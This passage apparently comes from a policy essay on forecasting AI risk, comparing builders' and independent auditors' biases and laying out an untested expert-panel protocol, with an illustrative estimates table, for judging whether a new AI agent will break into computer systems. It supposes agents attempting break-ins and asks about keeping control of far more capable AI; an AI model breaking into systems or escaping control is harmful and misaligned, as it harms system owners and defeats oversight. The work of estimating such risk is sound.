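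Paying AI auditors independently would not make them unbiased. An auditor who misses a disaster will get more blame than one who delays a harmless product, so auditors may exaggerate the danger. Some may come to expect failures everywhere, as safety testers can. Others may overrate how much auditing can control. Outside auditors also usually know less about the system than insiders do, especially if their agreement with the company limits what they can examine, as METR's did after the July 2026 attack.

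Separating auditors from builders therefore replaces one set of biases with another, but it can still help. If builders tend to be too confident and auditors too worried, a policymaker learns more from seeing both estimates than from seeing only the builders'. Separating the roles doesn't require quick feedback, but without feedback nobody can tell which group is closer to the truth.

### A protocol for one panel

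These methods could be combined as follows, although nobody has tested this combination. Suppose a government wants to estimate the chance that a new AI agent will break into a computer system during its first year of use. It recruits three people who build safeguards, three outside auditors and three experienced forecasters with no stake in the answer.

1. The organiser defines the agent, its safeguards and what counts as a break-in, and asks the experts to restate the question in their own words. Misreadings are easy to miss. The Forecasting Research Institute revised a report on its own panel after a critic noticed a mistake in how it had interpreted a question that asked people to predict other panelists' answers.
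2. The experts practise on 20 past tests of AI agents, some of which ended well and some badly, and see their scores.
3. They start from the record. If 4 of 40 similar agents broke into a system in their first year, the starting figure is 10%. Each expert writes down how the new agent differs from those 40.
4. They privately estimate the chance of a break-in with the safeguards and without them.
5. They imagine that the agent broke in and explain why, then imagine that it didn't and explain that too.
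6. They read one another's reasons without names attached, discuss them, and revise their estimates privately.
7. The organiser publishes the median, the individual estimates and the median for each group.

The estimates with safeguards might look like this:

| | First estimates | Revised estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Builders | 2%, 4%, 5% | 4%, 8%, 10% |
| Auditors | 10%, 20%, 40% | 10%, 18%, 30% |
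| Forecasters | 5%, 10%, 15% | 8%, 10%, 12% |

The median of all nine forecasts is 10% both times, but the gap between the builders' median and the auditors' has shrunk from 16 percentage points to 10. The organiser will have to compare the panel's forecasts for many agents with the results to tell whether anyone has become more accurate.

The estimates without safeguards allow an earlier check. If the panel's median estimate is 30% without safeguards and its forecast is 10% with them, it thinks the safeguards reduce the risk by about 20 points. Suppose closed tests then show that only 12% of similar agents attempt a break-in over a comparable period with the safeguards off. In that case, the safeguards can't be preventing nearly as much as the panel thought, even if its 10% forecast was about right.

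For AI far more capable than people, the panel would have no record to start from and no suitable practice questions, so a single percentage could hide how little the experts know. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests giving two numbers and illustrates this with a die. If one side certainly has a star and three others might, the chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6. Similarly, the panel might report that the chance of keeping control is at least 30% and could be as high as 80%. A government that saw only the midpoint, 55%, might not realise how little the panel knew.
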